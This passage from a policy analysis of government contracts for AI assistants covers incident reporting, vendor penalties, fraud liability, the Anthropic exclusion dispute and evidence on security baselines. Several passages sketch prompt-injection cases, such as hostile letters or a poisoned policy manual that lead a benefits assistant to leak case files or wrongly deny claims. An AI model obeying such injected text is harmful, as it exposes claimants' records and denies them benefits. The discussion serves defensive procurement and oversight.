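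Several existing rules keep incident reports confidential, at least in part. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, though from 2027 the state must publish an anonymised annual summary. The critical-infrastructure law shields reports from freedom of information requests. The Pentagon's DFARS 252.204-7009 limits what contractors may do with incident information that another company has reported. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* lists it alongside the reporting clause. The Pentagon needs this rule because it often hires contractors to help analyse the reports, and some of these contractors compete with the companies that filed them.

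An annual summary is too slow to protect anyone from an attack that is still spreading. A better arrangement would give each audience the information it can use. The vendor would send the full report, including the hostile text, in confidence to the agency and CISA. CISA would warn other users of the same model within a day or two, without naming the victim. The agency would tell the affected claimants as soon as it knew who they were, because they can protect themselves without knowing how the attack worked. Once other users had time to respond, the agency would publish a general account that named the vendor.

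Naming the vendor is the most contestable part. Companies will say it punishes those that report honestly, and they have a point if rivals stay silent. But taxpayers are paying for the system, and future buyers can't weigh a vendor's record if the government keeps it secret. A delay of perhaps 90 days would give the vendor time to fix what it can and keep the information useful to the next agency that asks for bids.

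### Speed against accuracy

Early reports are often wrong. In the first hours, a vendor may not know whether the assistant leaked any records, let alone how many. Writing the report may also take staff away from stopping the attack. Under the March draft, a vendor with contracts at 40 agencies would owe 1,200 daily updates for a 30-day incident, and most would report only that the investigation was continuing.

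A quick warning is still valuable if the agency can act on it. The October clause lets the government suspend use of the model at any time, so the benefits agency can turn the assistant off without proof of a leak. Suppose a day without the assistant's email costs $5,000 in staff time, and turning it off would prevent $500,000 of damage if there is a real leak. The agency should then turn it off whenever the chance of a real leak is above 1%. These figures are invented, but a leak will usually cost many times more than a day without the assistant's email, so the agency should want to hear about weak suspicions.

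Speed matters less when nobody can act on a report quickly. If a developer discovers that its model weights were stolen last year, taking an extra week to find out which version was stolen does little harm. The delay may even help, since agencies can do little with a vague warning. Frequent false alarms also teach staff to ignore warnings.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires reports in stages, which works better than a single deadline. The 24-hour warning can be short, the 72-hour notification adds an initial assessment, and the final report explains the cause. The benefits agency could adapt this by requiring the vendor to phone its security desk within an hour or so when there is something the agency can switch off. A written report would be due within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the fix. The vendor could send updates daily for the first week, then only when it learned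 something new.

The contract should also let a vendor correct an early report without penalty if the report was honest when made. Otherwise the vendor's lawyers will delay the first warning until they are satisfied that nothing in it creates legal risk, and the agency will learn too late of an attack it could have stopped.

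## What happens to a vendor that breaks the rules or hides an incident?

A vendor that discovers a leak can compare what it would lose by reporting it with what it would lose if it hid the leak and got caught. The loss from getting caught depends on which penalties the government can impose and how likely it is to use them.

### From a warning to a fraud case

US federal contracting has a range of penalties, listed here from the mildest to the most severe.

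| Penalty | Who can impose it | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Demand to fix | The contracting officer | The vendor is failing to meet a contract term |
| Suspended use | The agency, under GSA's clause | Nothing |
| Withheld payment | The contracting officer | The service does not match the contract |
| Termination for cause | The contracting officer, subject to appeal | A default that the vendor has neither fixed nor excused |
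| Poor performance record | The contracting officer, with a review if the vendor objects | Facts that support the rating |
| Exclusion from future contracts | A senior agency official | More likely than not, the vendor did something that makes it unfit for government work |
| Fraud liability | A court, in a suit by the Justice Department or a whistleblower | A knowingly false claim for payment, on a point that mattered |

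Agencies often demand a fix through a cure notice, which gives the vendor at least ten days to correct a failure. That is reasonable for a problem such as a missing log. If case files are leaking, ten days is far too long, and the agency needs to suspend use of the system.

GSA made suspension easier in the final version of its AI clause. The June draft let the government suspend use of a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", Will reports, while the October text lets it suspend use at any time and drops that end point. Suspension hardly punishes a vendor that still collects a flat subscription fee, so a suspension order should also stop the fee until use resumes. Withholding payment doesn't work either if the agency has already paid for the whole year.

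The government can end almost any contract for its own convenience without proving fault, but it then pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping. It avoids most of those payments if it terminates for cause. If the vendor appeals and wins, the termination usually becomes one for convenience, so contracting officers want good evidence before they terminate for cause.

After a termination for cause, GSA's clause also makes the vendor liable for decommissioning costs, up to 25% of the affected order. Suppose the benefits agency's order is worth $2 million, and removing the assistant, testing a replacement and retraining caseworkers costs $900,000. The vendor owes at most $500,000, so the agency pays at least $400,000. The cap lets a small firm estimate its maximum liability, but it gives the agency the least protection on the cheapest contracts.

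A poor performance record can hurt a vendor more than losing the order, because other agencies consult the record when they compare bids. Debarment, the usual form of exclusion, goes further by barring a company from new contracts across the federal government, generally for up to three years. Its purpose is to protect the government rather than punish the vendor, so a vendor that has replaced the people responsible and repaired its controls may avoid it. A vendor that hides an incident can be debarred if a senior manager knowingly fails to promptly disclose credible evidence that the company violated the False Claims Act.

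### How a false security statement becomes fraud

The US False Claims Act penalises knowingly false claims for government money. A vendor can be liable if it promised a security control for an AI assistant, knew the control was missing and invoiced the government anyway, even if the invoice doesn't mention security.

"Knowingly" covers deliberate lying, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, but not an honest mistake. A manager who signs an attestation because the design document contains the right rule may have made an honest mistake, but would face much greater legal risk if an engineer had sent a warning that the rule did not work.

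The false statement must also be material, meaning it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this standard demanding. An agency cannot meet it just by labelling every requirement a condition of payment, and continuing to pay after learning of a violation is strong evidence that the violation was not material. If the benefits agency finds a missing control but needs to keep the assistant running, it should therefore object in writing and set a deadline for fixing the problem.

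A vendor that loses in court owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim. Suppose the agency paid $2 million in 12 monthly invoices because the vendor had signed a statement saying the assistant could open only the current case. If the assistant was worth only $1.5 million without that limit, the loss is $500,000 and triple damages are $1.5 million. Penalties on the 12 invoices add $168,000 to $348,000. If the court decides the assistant was worthless to the agency, the loss is the full $2 million and triple damages rise to $6 million.

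Employees often know about a missing control before the government does. The act lets them sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery, normally 15% to 25% if the Justice Department joins the case and 25% to 30% if it does not. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 such suits in fiscal 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026), and total recoveries under the act exceeded $6.8 billion. The National Law Review puts cybersecurity recoveries in 2025 at more than $50 million, under 1% of the total.

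The Justice Department started its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021. It said it would pursue vendors that sold deficient products, misrepresented their security practices, or knowingly broke duties to monitor and report incidents. Five of the settlements since then illustrate the range.

| Company and year | Amount | What it allegedly misstated | How the case arose |
|---|---|---|---|
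| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | $9 million | Its compliance with security rules in Pentagon and NASA contracts | A former security executive sued |
| Verizon, 2023 | $4.1 million | That an internet service for agencies had all the required controls | The company reported itself |
| Health Net Federal Services, 2025 | $11.25 million | Its security compliance in running a military health programme | A government investigation |
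| MORSECORP, 2025 | $4.6 million | Its score on the Pentagon's 110 requirements | A whistleblower sued |
| LOGZONE, 2026 | $507,144 | Its compliance with security rules in two Navy contracts | An investigation involving the Navy, the Army and the Pentagon's contract managers |

The MORSECORP case comes closest to hiding bad news. The company had scored itself 104 out of 110. In July 2022 a consultant told it that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. According to Alston & Bird, LOGZONE's alleged failures lasted nearly four years, from May 2021 to March 2025. Its settlement was small, but Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) treats it as a sign that the Justice Department is examining self-assessments more closely. If so, the suspension of outside CMMC audits makes fraud cases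 more important, because they are one of the few remaining reasons for vendors to score themselves honestly.

According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a missing security control can be enough for a Justice Department cyber-fraud case even without a data breach, because the department bases these cases on the contract. The firm also says that the department rarely joins and litigates such suits, and that most of the cases it settles begin with whistleblowers. A vendor may therefore face little risk if the few employees who know about a violation are too loyal or too afraid to report it.

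None of the five cases concerned an AI system, and there appears to be no public settlement under the act over the security of one. Two other settlements offer close comparisons. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in 2025 over allegations that it sold agencies machines with software vulnerabilities and lacked an adequate product security programme. A case over an AI assistant would probably also concern the product rather than the vendor's own network. In 2024 Guidehouse and Nan McKay paid $11.3 million over a website for rental assistance in New York. They had not completed the required security tests before launch, and the state shut the site down after about 12 hours because applicants' personal details had appeared online.

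A vendor that skipped required tests with hostile letters could face much the same claim. A vendor that had promised only "strong protection against prompt injection" would be harder to sue, because nobody could say exactly when that promise became false. A promise that an assistant "cannot open any file its user cannot open" is more precise, since it is either true or false on a given day.

### When does it pay to report?

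Suppose reporting an incident costs a vendor *R*, hiding it costs *S* if it is discovered, and the chance of discovery is *p*. A vendor that cares only about money will report the incident when *R* is less than *pS*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose reporting a leak would cost a vendor $400,000 in investigation, refunds and lost renewals, and getting caught hiding it would cost $2 million. If the vendor puts the chance of getting caught at 10%, the expected cost of hiding the leak is $200,000, so the vendor hides it. The vendor would report the leak if it put that chance above 20%, which is the cost of reporting divided by the cost of getting caught.

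| Change to the rules | *R* | *p* | *S* | *pS* | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | Hide |
| The agency gets the logs and reads them | $400,000 | 30% | $2 million | $600,000 | Report |
| Whistleblowers get rewards and protection | $400,000 | 33.6% | $2 million | $673,000 | Report |
| A safe harbour covers prompt reports | $150,000 | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | Report |
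| Hiding costs an extra $25,000 a day | $400,000 | 10% | $4.5 million | $450,000 | Report |

Log access raises *p* only if somebody looks at the logs. The agency could compare the files the assistant opened with the cases its users were working on, and the vendor should know that the agency does this.

The whistleblower figure assumes that ten employees know about the leak and that each has an independent 3% chance of telling the government. The chance that nobody tells and nobody finds out in some other way is 0.9 × 0.97¹⁰, or 66.4%, so the chance of discovery is 33.6%. But if the vendor kept the secret among three people, the chance of discovery would fall to about 18%, and hiding the leak would again be cheaper. A contract can make this harder by requiring the vendor to send security alerts automatically to a fixed group of its own staff, including somebody outside the team responsible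 for the product.

A safe harbour is a rule that spares a company some penalty if it meets set conditions. The False Claims Act has a limited one. A court can order double damages instead of triple if the company tells the government everything it knows within 30 days of learning it, cooperates fully and comes forward before any case has begun. Mintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under the False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) includes self-disclosure among the lessons of that year's settlements. The benefits agency could go further by promising in its contract that a prompt, honest report will not lead to termination or a poor performance rating.

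The promise should have limits, because if reporting cost the vendor nothing, it would have less reason to prevent leaks. The vendor should still pay to repair the flaw and warn claimants, and it should get no protection for a control it falsely said it had.

The daily charge in the last row assumes that the agency discovers the leak after 100 days, which adds $2.5 million to *S*. This kind of penalty can backfire if it also applies to vendors that report late. A vendor that reported after 60 days would owe $1.5 million in charges on top of the original $400,000, while the expected cost of staying quiet would still be about $450,000, so it would have a strong reason never to report. The full charge should apply only when somebody else exposes the incident. Vendors that report late should pay a much smaller one.

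A real company's choice also depends on who makes it. A sales director may lose a bonus if the agency doesn't renew, and may have moved to another job before anyone investigates. For the director, *R* is large and *S* is close to zero, whatever their values for the company. One remedy is to require a senior executive to sign an annual statement that the vendor has reported every incident it knows about. This gives the executive a personal reason to ask questions, and if the vendor has hidden an incident, the false statement is easier to prosecute than silence.

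### When the penalties have little force

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their AI assistants for $1 per agency for a year, and Google soon offered its own for 47 cents. These prices save money but nearly eliminate any penalty based on them. Triple damages on a $1 contract are at most $3, and the 25% cap on decommissioning costs comes to 25 cents. The False Claims Act would add a penalty for the false invoice, but even $29,000 is tiny compared with the harm from a large leak of medical records. The government could also try to recover the cost of cleaning up after the leak, but it is doubtful that the act covers this.

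A vendor that sells its assistant for a dollar may still have a lot to lose, because it presumably hopes to charge much more later and exclusion would end that hope. But a penalty that depends on future sales has little effect on a vendor that plans to leave the market, and it gives the agency no money to pay for the damage. Setting compensation by the number of people affected would work better. At $50 for each claimant whose file leaks, an incident affecting 10,000 people would cost the vendor $500,000, whatever the agency had paid for the assistant. Contract law requires such sums to be a reasonable forecast of the harm, and $50 might be one if it covers a letter, a helpline and some fraud monitoring. Vendors may refuse to take on this risk for a dollar, in which case the agency would know that it was carrying the risk itself.

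With an open-weight model, there may be no vendor to penalise. If a contractor hosts the model or builds the assistant around it, the agency can hold that contractor responsible. If the agency's own staff download and run the model, the developer has promised the agency nothing, so the agency cannot rely on penalties to make up for a missing control.

Penalties also lose force when the agency cannot manage without the vendor. The Pentagon decided in March 2026 that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, but it allowed up to 180 days to remove the company's products from its systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An agency that needs six months to replace a model cannot credibly threaten to drop it immediately. The benefits agency could keep a second model tested and ready, even a somewhat worse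 one. It could also rely on smaller penalties it would actually use, such as reducing the vendor's fee for each month a control is missing.

### Excluding a vendor: the Anthropic dispute

The Anthropic case began with a dispute over permitted uses, not a security failure. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

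On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

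On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law at issue in that case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts and did not cover an open disagreement over contract terms.

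The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority held that the act requires no hostile motive, so the exclusion depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive and intentionally subversive acts. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case and strongly criticises the ruling.

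On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 act stands even though Anthropic won in California.

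The Pentagon had a serious concern about a vendor reserving control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. A commander can reasonably want a tool without such conditions. But the Pentagon could have addressed this concern by choosing another vendor, which Lin agreed it was free to do, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move.

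Ignoring motive makes some sense when the danger is hidden, since a disabled system does the same harm whether a spy or a careless engineer disabled it. It makes less sense for a restriction written into a contract, because the buyer can read it and refuse to sign. A government should exclude a vendor on security grounds only for a security problem, such as a missing control, an incident the vendor hid or a foreign government's power over it.

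The vendor should also hear the evidence before the decision takes effect. In a four-page risk memo, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. Anthropic showed in court, with uncontradicted evidence, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might poison a future version. A week's notice would probably have exposed the memo's mistake.

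In an emergency, advance notice could give a hostile vendor time to destroy evidence or copy data. The agency can respond by suspending use at once, as GSA's clause already permits, and then taking a few weeks to decide on exclusion. The Pentagon did almost the reverse when it announced the exclusion first and gave itself months to stop using the product.

Whoever assesses a vendor's risk should not be in a dispute with that vendor. Pentagon regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the memo. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure would work and to explain to Congress which alternatives the department considered. Lin found that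 Hegseth had only asserted that no less intrusive measure would work.

An exclusion should cover only the uses that create the risk. Section 3252 covers national security systems, but Hegseth's announcement would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for that restriction. An exclusion should also have an end date or a process for reinstatement, as ordinary debarment does, because a vendor that can never return has little reason to fix the problem.

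These limits also matter for incident reporting, because vendors may hide incidents if they believe any bad news could get them blacklisted. In the earlier example, a 5% chance that a report leads to an exclusion costing $20 million would raise *R* from $400,000 to $1.4 million. If a vendor caught hiding the leak faced a 50% chance of the same exclusion, *S* would rise to $12 million, six times its earlier value. The expected cost of hiding would still be only $1.2 million, less than the cost of reporting, so the vendor would keep quiet.

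## Do baselines and mandatory reporting improve security?

Nobody appears to have shown that a baseline or a reporting duty made an AI system bought by a government more secure. GSA's clause has been in force for only about seven weeks, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems have not started to apply. Some models became harder to manipulate during 2025, but their developers had commercial reasons to improve them anyway. The evidence on outcomes comes from ordinary cybersecurity, and only some of it applies to AI.

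### The record of Cyber Essentials

The UK's Cyber Essentials is a useful precedent because the government requires its five controls for certain contracts and several researchers have examined whether the controls work.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, took a random sample of 200 software vulnerabilities from the 10,488 that a public database had recorded over two years. It studied four small and medium-sized firms: a finance company, a scientific specialist, a web developer and a hotel business. Two researchers independently judged which vulnerabilities applied to each firm and whether the controls would stop an attacker from using them.

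Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls fully mitigated 95 of these (69.3%), partly mitigated 40 (29.2%) and did not mitigate two (1.5%). In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would have been safe only after someone else released a fix. The British government says that the controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities, which is true only if the partial cases are included.

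These are judgments about what the controls would do if firms applied them almost perfectly. They also cover only remote attacks with widely available tools, so they leave out dishonest employees, phishing and attackers who pick a particular target. The result applies to the benefits assistant's servers and accounts, which face the same attacks as any other firm's.

The study's findings apply poorly to AI models. Installing security updates helped most in the study, and access control helped least. For an assistant that reads messages from strangers, the order is probably reversed, because no update eliminates prompt injection, while tight permissions limit what a successful attack can reach.

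Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, used a security company's reports on 50 real breaches, 45 of which had enough detail to analyse. They drew each attack as a tree of events and marked where a control would have cut off a branch. They concluded that the five Cyber Essentials controls could have stopped most of the attacks at the first stage. Once an intruder had got further in, the victim often also needed backups, trained staff, logging and monitoring.

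Judging the controls in hindsight overstates their effect, since an attacker who finds one route blocked may try another. The finding about later stages still supports containment controls for AI, which matter once the model has failed.

#### Fewer insurance claims

Neither study measured whether certified firms suffer fewer attacks. The best-known figure on this is from DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister later cited a newer figure of 92%.

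Careful firms are more likely to certify, so certified firms could make fewer claims even if the certificate itself did nothing. Suppose careful firms make 2 claims a year per 100 policies and careless firms make 10. If all the certified firms were careful and all the others careless, the certified group would make 80% fewer claims. In a less extreme case, where careful firms made up 90% of the certified group and half of the uncertified group, the certified group would still make 53% fewer claims.

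The insurance itself may add to the gap. Smaller British organisations get £25,000 of cover free with their certificate, and some probably forget they have it. A firm that bought the same policy separately is more likely to remember to claim. Certification could still have a large effect, but its size cannot be determined from this figure.

The evaluation surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Following firms from before they certified would have dealt better with self-selection but taken longer. The contract rule offers another way to deal with self-selection. About 35% of holders said they had first certified mainly because a contract required it, compared with 16% who mainly wanted better security. The first group did not certify out of unusual caution, so comparing their claims before and after certification would be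 much more informative than the headline figure.

Buyers most need to know whether requiring the certificate from suppliers reduces incidents. In the evaluation of the scheme, 8% of holders had noticed fewer incidents since using it to manage supplier risks, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say. Incidents at suppliers are rare and often hidden, so these answers are only weak evidence against the scheme, but they do not support the minister's claim, in a speech the day the evaluation was published, that the requirement reduces incidents.

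The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* points out that the UK celebrated the scheme while cyberattacks were at record highs. But fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate, so attacks could have reached those highs even if the controls worked well.

The scheme shows that a purchasing rule can change what companies do. Certifications rose from 500 a month in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024, and DSIT attributes the growth mainly to government contracts. An AI baseline could probably get vendors to adopt controls in the same way. Whether those controls would stop attacks depends on which ones the government picks.

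### What breach-notification laws achieved

The effects of disclosure are easier to study because US states passed breach-notification laws at different times. These laws require companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen or exposed. By the end of 2009, 45 states had one.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared identity-theft complaints across states from 2002 to 2009, controlling for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes. They found that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect could come from companies protecting data better or from people protecting themselves, for instance by closing accounts after a warning.

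Counting reported breaches would not have shown whether the laws improved security. Romanosky and colleagues explain that reported breaches go up after a state passes a disclosure law because companies have to reveal breaches they would once have kept quiet. Reports of AI incidents will rise for the same reason. If agencies receive twice as many in 2027 as in 2026, attacks may have doubled, or the reporting rules may have started to work.

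Aniket Kesari later studied which parts of data breach notification laws mattered. According to Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, while the basic duty to tell consumers had only a small effect. Laws that made companies report even low-risk breaches increased identity-theft reports by 4%.

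The increase may occur because people stop reading notices when they get too many. Notices may also prompt people to check their accounts and report fraud they would otherwise have missed, in which case part of the increase reflects better detection. For an AI contract, Kesari's results support sending reports to an authority that can act on them and keeping trivial events out of the urgent channel.

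Findings about identity theft apply imperfectly to AI systems, because identity theft has an identifiable victim who can complain. If a poisoned policy manual leads an assistant to refuse benefits to people who qualify, the claimants may never suspect an attack. An outcome study would miss this harm unless the agency checked the assistant's work against the original files.

#### Do customers punish a breached company?

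Supporters of disclosure often assume that customers will leave a company that admits to a breach. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested this in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* using the 2014 breach at Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain. Criminals got into its network with a supplier's stolen login and took 56 million card numbers.

All Home Depot stores were affected, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They reasoned that angry customers could switch most easily where a rival Lowe's store was nearby, so they compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, over 20 weeks around the disclosure. They found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost sales.

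The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a relative drop of around 16%, which would be a serious punishment for Home Depot. The count of store visits, however, rules out a relative drop of more than about 5%. The data cover only debit-card purchases through one bank, and the comparison would not detect a loss of customers if they stopped shopping at every store at the same rate.

Disclosure to a government agency may work better than disclosure to shoppers, though these studies did not test that. An agency can read the incident report, reduce the vendor's fee and decide not to renew the contract. Shoppers seldom think about payment security when they choose a store, and benefits claimants cannot switch to another provider, so neither group can be relied on to penalize a vendor for poor security.

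### What companies keep to themselves

Studies of disclosed attacks can mislead if companies disclose mainly the mild ones. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne divided attacks on listed US companies between 2010 and 2015 into those the company disclosed promptly and those it kept quiet about until outsiders found out (*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

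| Type of attack | Average fall in share value, first three days | Average fall, first month |
|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed it | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| Outsiders discovered it | 1.5% | 3.56% |

Investors may have been punishing the secrecy as well as the attack. But when the researchers also rated attacks by type of data, number of records and source of the breach, they again found that companies had withheld the worse ones. They estimate that managers disclosed an attack only once investors already saw a 40% chance that one had happened. The sample includes only hidden attacks that eventually came out, so nobody knows how bad the ones that stayed hidden were.

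A vendor of an AI assistant has the same temptation to withhold incidents, and fewer outsiders are watching. A stolen card number shows up on a bank statement, but a prompt injection that copies a case file may leave a trace only in the vendor's logs. In the study, companies followed by more analysts withheld less. That suggests an agency should read the logs itself rather than wait for the vendor to report an incident.

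The wording of the reporting duty also matters. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it when state law clearly required them to report than when it left more to their discretion. That is a reason to add a list of specific events, such as "the assistant opened a file its user had no right to see", to the "material" violations in GSA's October clause.

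### Faster reports from listed companies

Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has required listed companies to report material cyber incidents on a public form, the 8-K. In the doctoral thesis *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, Bell (2026) finds that companies now disclose breaches much sooner after discovering them. The first reports are shorter and less specific than before, but companies more often follow them up. Investors also react more strongly to 8-K reports than to other breach disclosures, even after allowing for the severity of the breach.

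Reporting in stages looks promising as long as the contract requires the follow-up, because the first report may leave out what the agency most needs. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 disclosures by 48 companies and found that fewer than 10% of the incidents came with a description of their material impact, according to a summary in *Cyber Disclosure* (2024).

Companies have also used a voluntary item to disclose incidents that they had not judged material or had not yet assessed. By May 2026, 50 companies had filed under this item and 29 under the mandatory item for material incidents (ComplianceHub, 2026). Some of the 50 were probably being cautious, and others may have wanted to avoid the word "material".

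The SEC also made companies describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent* reports on a study of 3,440 companies, which found that investors were indifferent to the first such descriptions. Their indifference is reasonable, because a badly run company can write a page about committees and policies as well as a good one can. An agency should expect to learn little from a vendor's general account of its AI governance, and should focus its disclosure requirements on incidents and test results.

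In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to withdraw both requirements or narrow them substantially (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). The studies so far have measured speed, detail and share prices, but not whether companies had fewer breaches, so they cannot settle whether the rules are worth keeping for security reasons.

### A reason to doubt sanctions for silence

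Before a government can fine a company for failing to report a breach, it has to find the breach and decide whether the company knew about it. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, built a mathematical model of this problem, in which a regulator audits companies and penalises those with unreported breaches. The results depend on how easily a breach at one company harms others, how well the authority turns reports into useful advice, how many breaches companies fail to notice, and what reporting costs them.

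In Laube and Böhme's model of mandatory breach reporting, the auditor cannot tell a vendor that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. A vendor that detects only half of its breaches can report every one it finds and still face penalties for the rest. A small penalty will not stop dishonest vendors from hiding breaches, and a large one falls heavily on honest vendors. Laube and Böhme find it difficult to set a penalty that leaves society better off, even with optimistic assumptions about how useful the reports are.

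*Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a second model, in which a reporting duty can lead companies to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. A company that faces penalties for missing a breach has a reason to spend money on detection even if spending it on prevention would do more good.

Both results are theoretical predictions, and an AI contract can change the assumptions behind them. If the vendor must keep complete logs and let the agency inspect them, the agency can often work out whether the vendor's staff saw an alert and ignored it. The contract can also penalise missing logs, which an auditor can verify without proving what anybody knew. The baseline can prescribe preventive controls, so that the vendor cannot neglect permissions in order to improve its alarms. The second model is a good argument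 for combining a baseline with a reporting duty.

### What governments do with the reports

Laube and Böhme's model assumes that an authority can turn reports into useful advice, which GAO audits suggest is optimistic. GAO reported in January 2022 that agencies had shared information slowly and with difficulty when responding to the SolarWinds attack and a later attack on Microsoft's email software. They had also preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence available to investigators.

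That November, GAO reported that the Pentagon had recorded more than 12,000 cyber incidents since 2015, but that its records were often incomplete. The department had also not decided whether to tell everyone concerned about incidents that its cybersecurity providers detected at defence contractors. Even a prompt, accurate report about one contractor might therefore never reach another facing the same attack.

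In December 2023, GAO found that 20 of 23 large civilian agencies had missed a deadline for keeping the logs needed to investigate incidents. If CISA warned these agencies that a hidden line of text in letters could manipulate a popular AI model, an agency without good logs could block the line in future letters but could not find out whether its AI assistant had already obeyed it. Agencies may have improved since then, but the audit looked at ordinary systems, which are easier to log than AI agents.

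Public records of AI incidents don't show whether baselines and mandatory reporting improve security. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, using the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so the total depends on what journalists notice. It also covers every kind of harm, including faked images and faulty cars, not only security failures. The number of AI systems in use is unknown, so the total can't be converted into a rate.

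Kim and Kesari's study of state AI contracts shows how little the contracts contained about security, but not whether agencies enforced those terms or whether attackers breached the systems. A study that matched contract terms to later incidents would be far more useful, but it would require agencies to record both and enough incidents to compare.

### Can procurement staff judge AI security?

Schoemaker notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring an AI training programme for federal acquisition staff. Staff who take the course may still be unable to judge a vendor's evidence, and there seems to be no published test of whether trained staff choose more secure AI systems.

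A training school could test its course at little cost by giving contracting staff two invented bids for the benefits assistant. One bidder reports that its product obeyed 2 of 300 hostile letters written by attackers who adapted their attacks to it. The other reports no failures on a list of 300 known attacks. An untrained buyer may well prefer the second bid, although its test was much easier. Comparing the choices of trained and untrained staff would show whether the course taught anything useful.

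Security specialists could help, but governments struggle to hire enough of them. In January 2025, the UK's National Audit Office reported that one in three government cyber security roles were vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. Specialists who can attack an AI agent are even scarcer, and AI companies pay them more than governments do.

For most purchases, contracting officers need to know which facts to ask a specialist about, such as whether the system can send anything outside the agency, so not all of them need to become security experts. They also need less judgment to apply prescribed controls than to apply a requirement for "appropriate" defences.

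### Checklists

The dissertation *Mind the security gap* notes that some British organisations suffered high-profile attacks while they held Cyber Essentials certificates. The scheme was never presented as a guarantee against attack, and these cases confirm that it is not one, but they do not show whether certified organisations are successfully attacked more or less often than others.

In DSIT's survey, 76% of certified firms said they had taken further preventive steps beyond the checklist, which suggests that certification had not made them complacent. They were also more worried about attacks than firms that had never certified (5.8 against 3.7 on a ten-point scale). However, the answers are self-reported, and uncertified firms were just as confident in their grasp of security, so the survey is better evidence about attitudes than about conduct.

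A short list of basic controls can also catch failures that a sophisticated risk-assessment process misses, such as an administrator account that still uses the default password. Of 53 organisations in the survey that held the broader ISO 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic Cyber Essentials controls.

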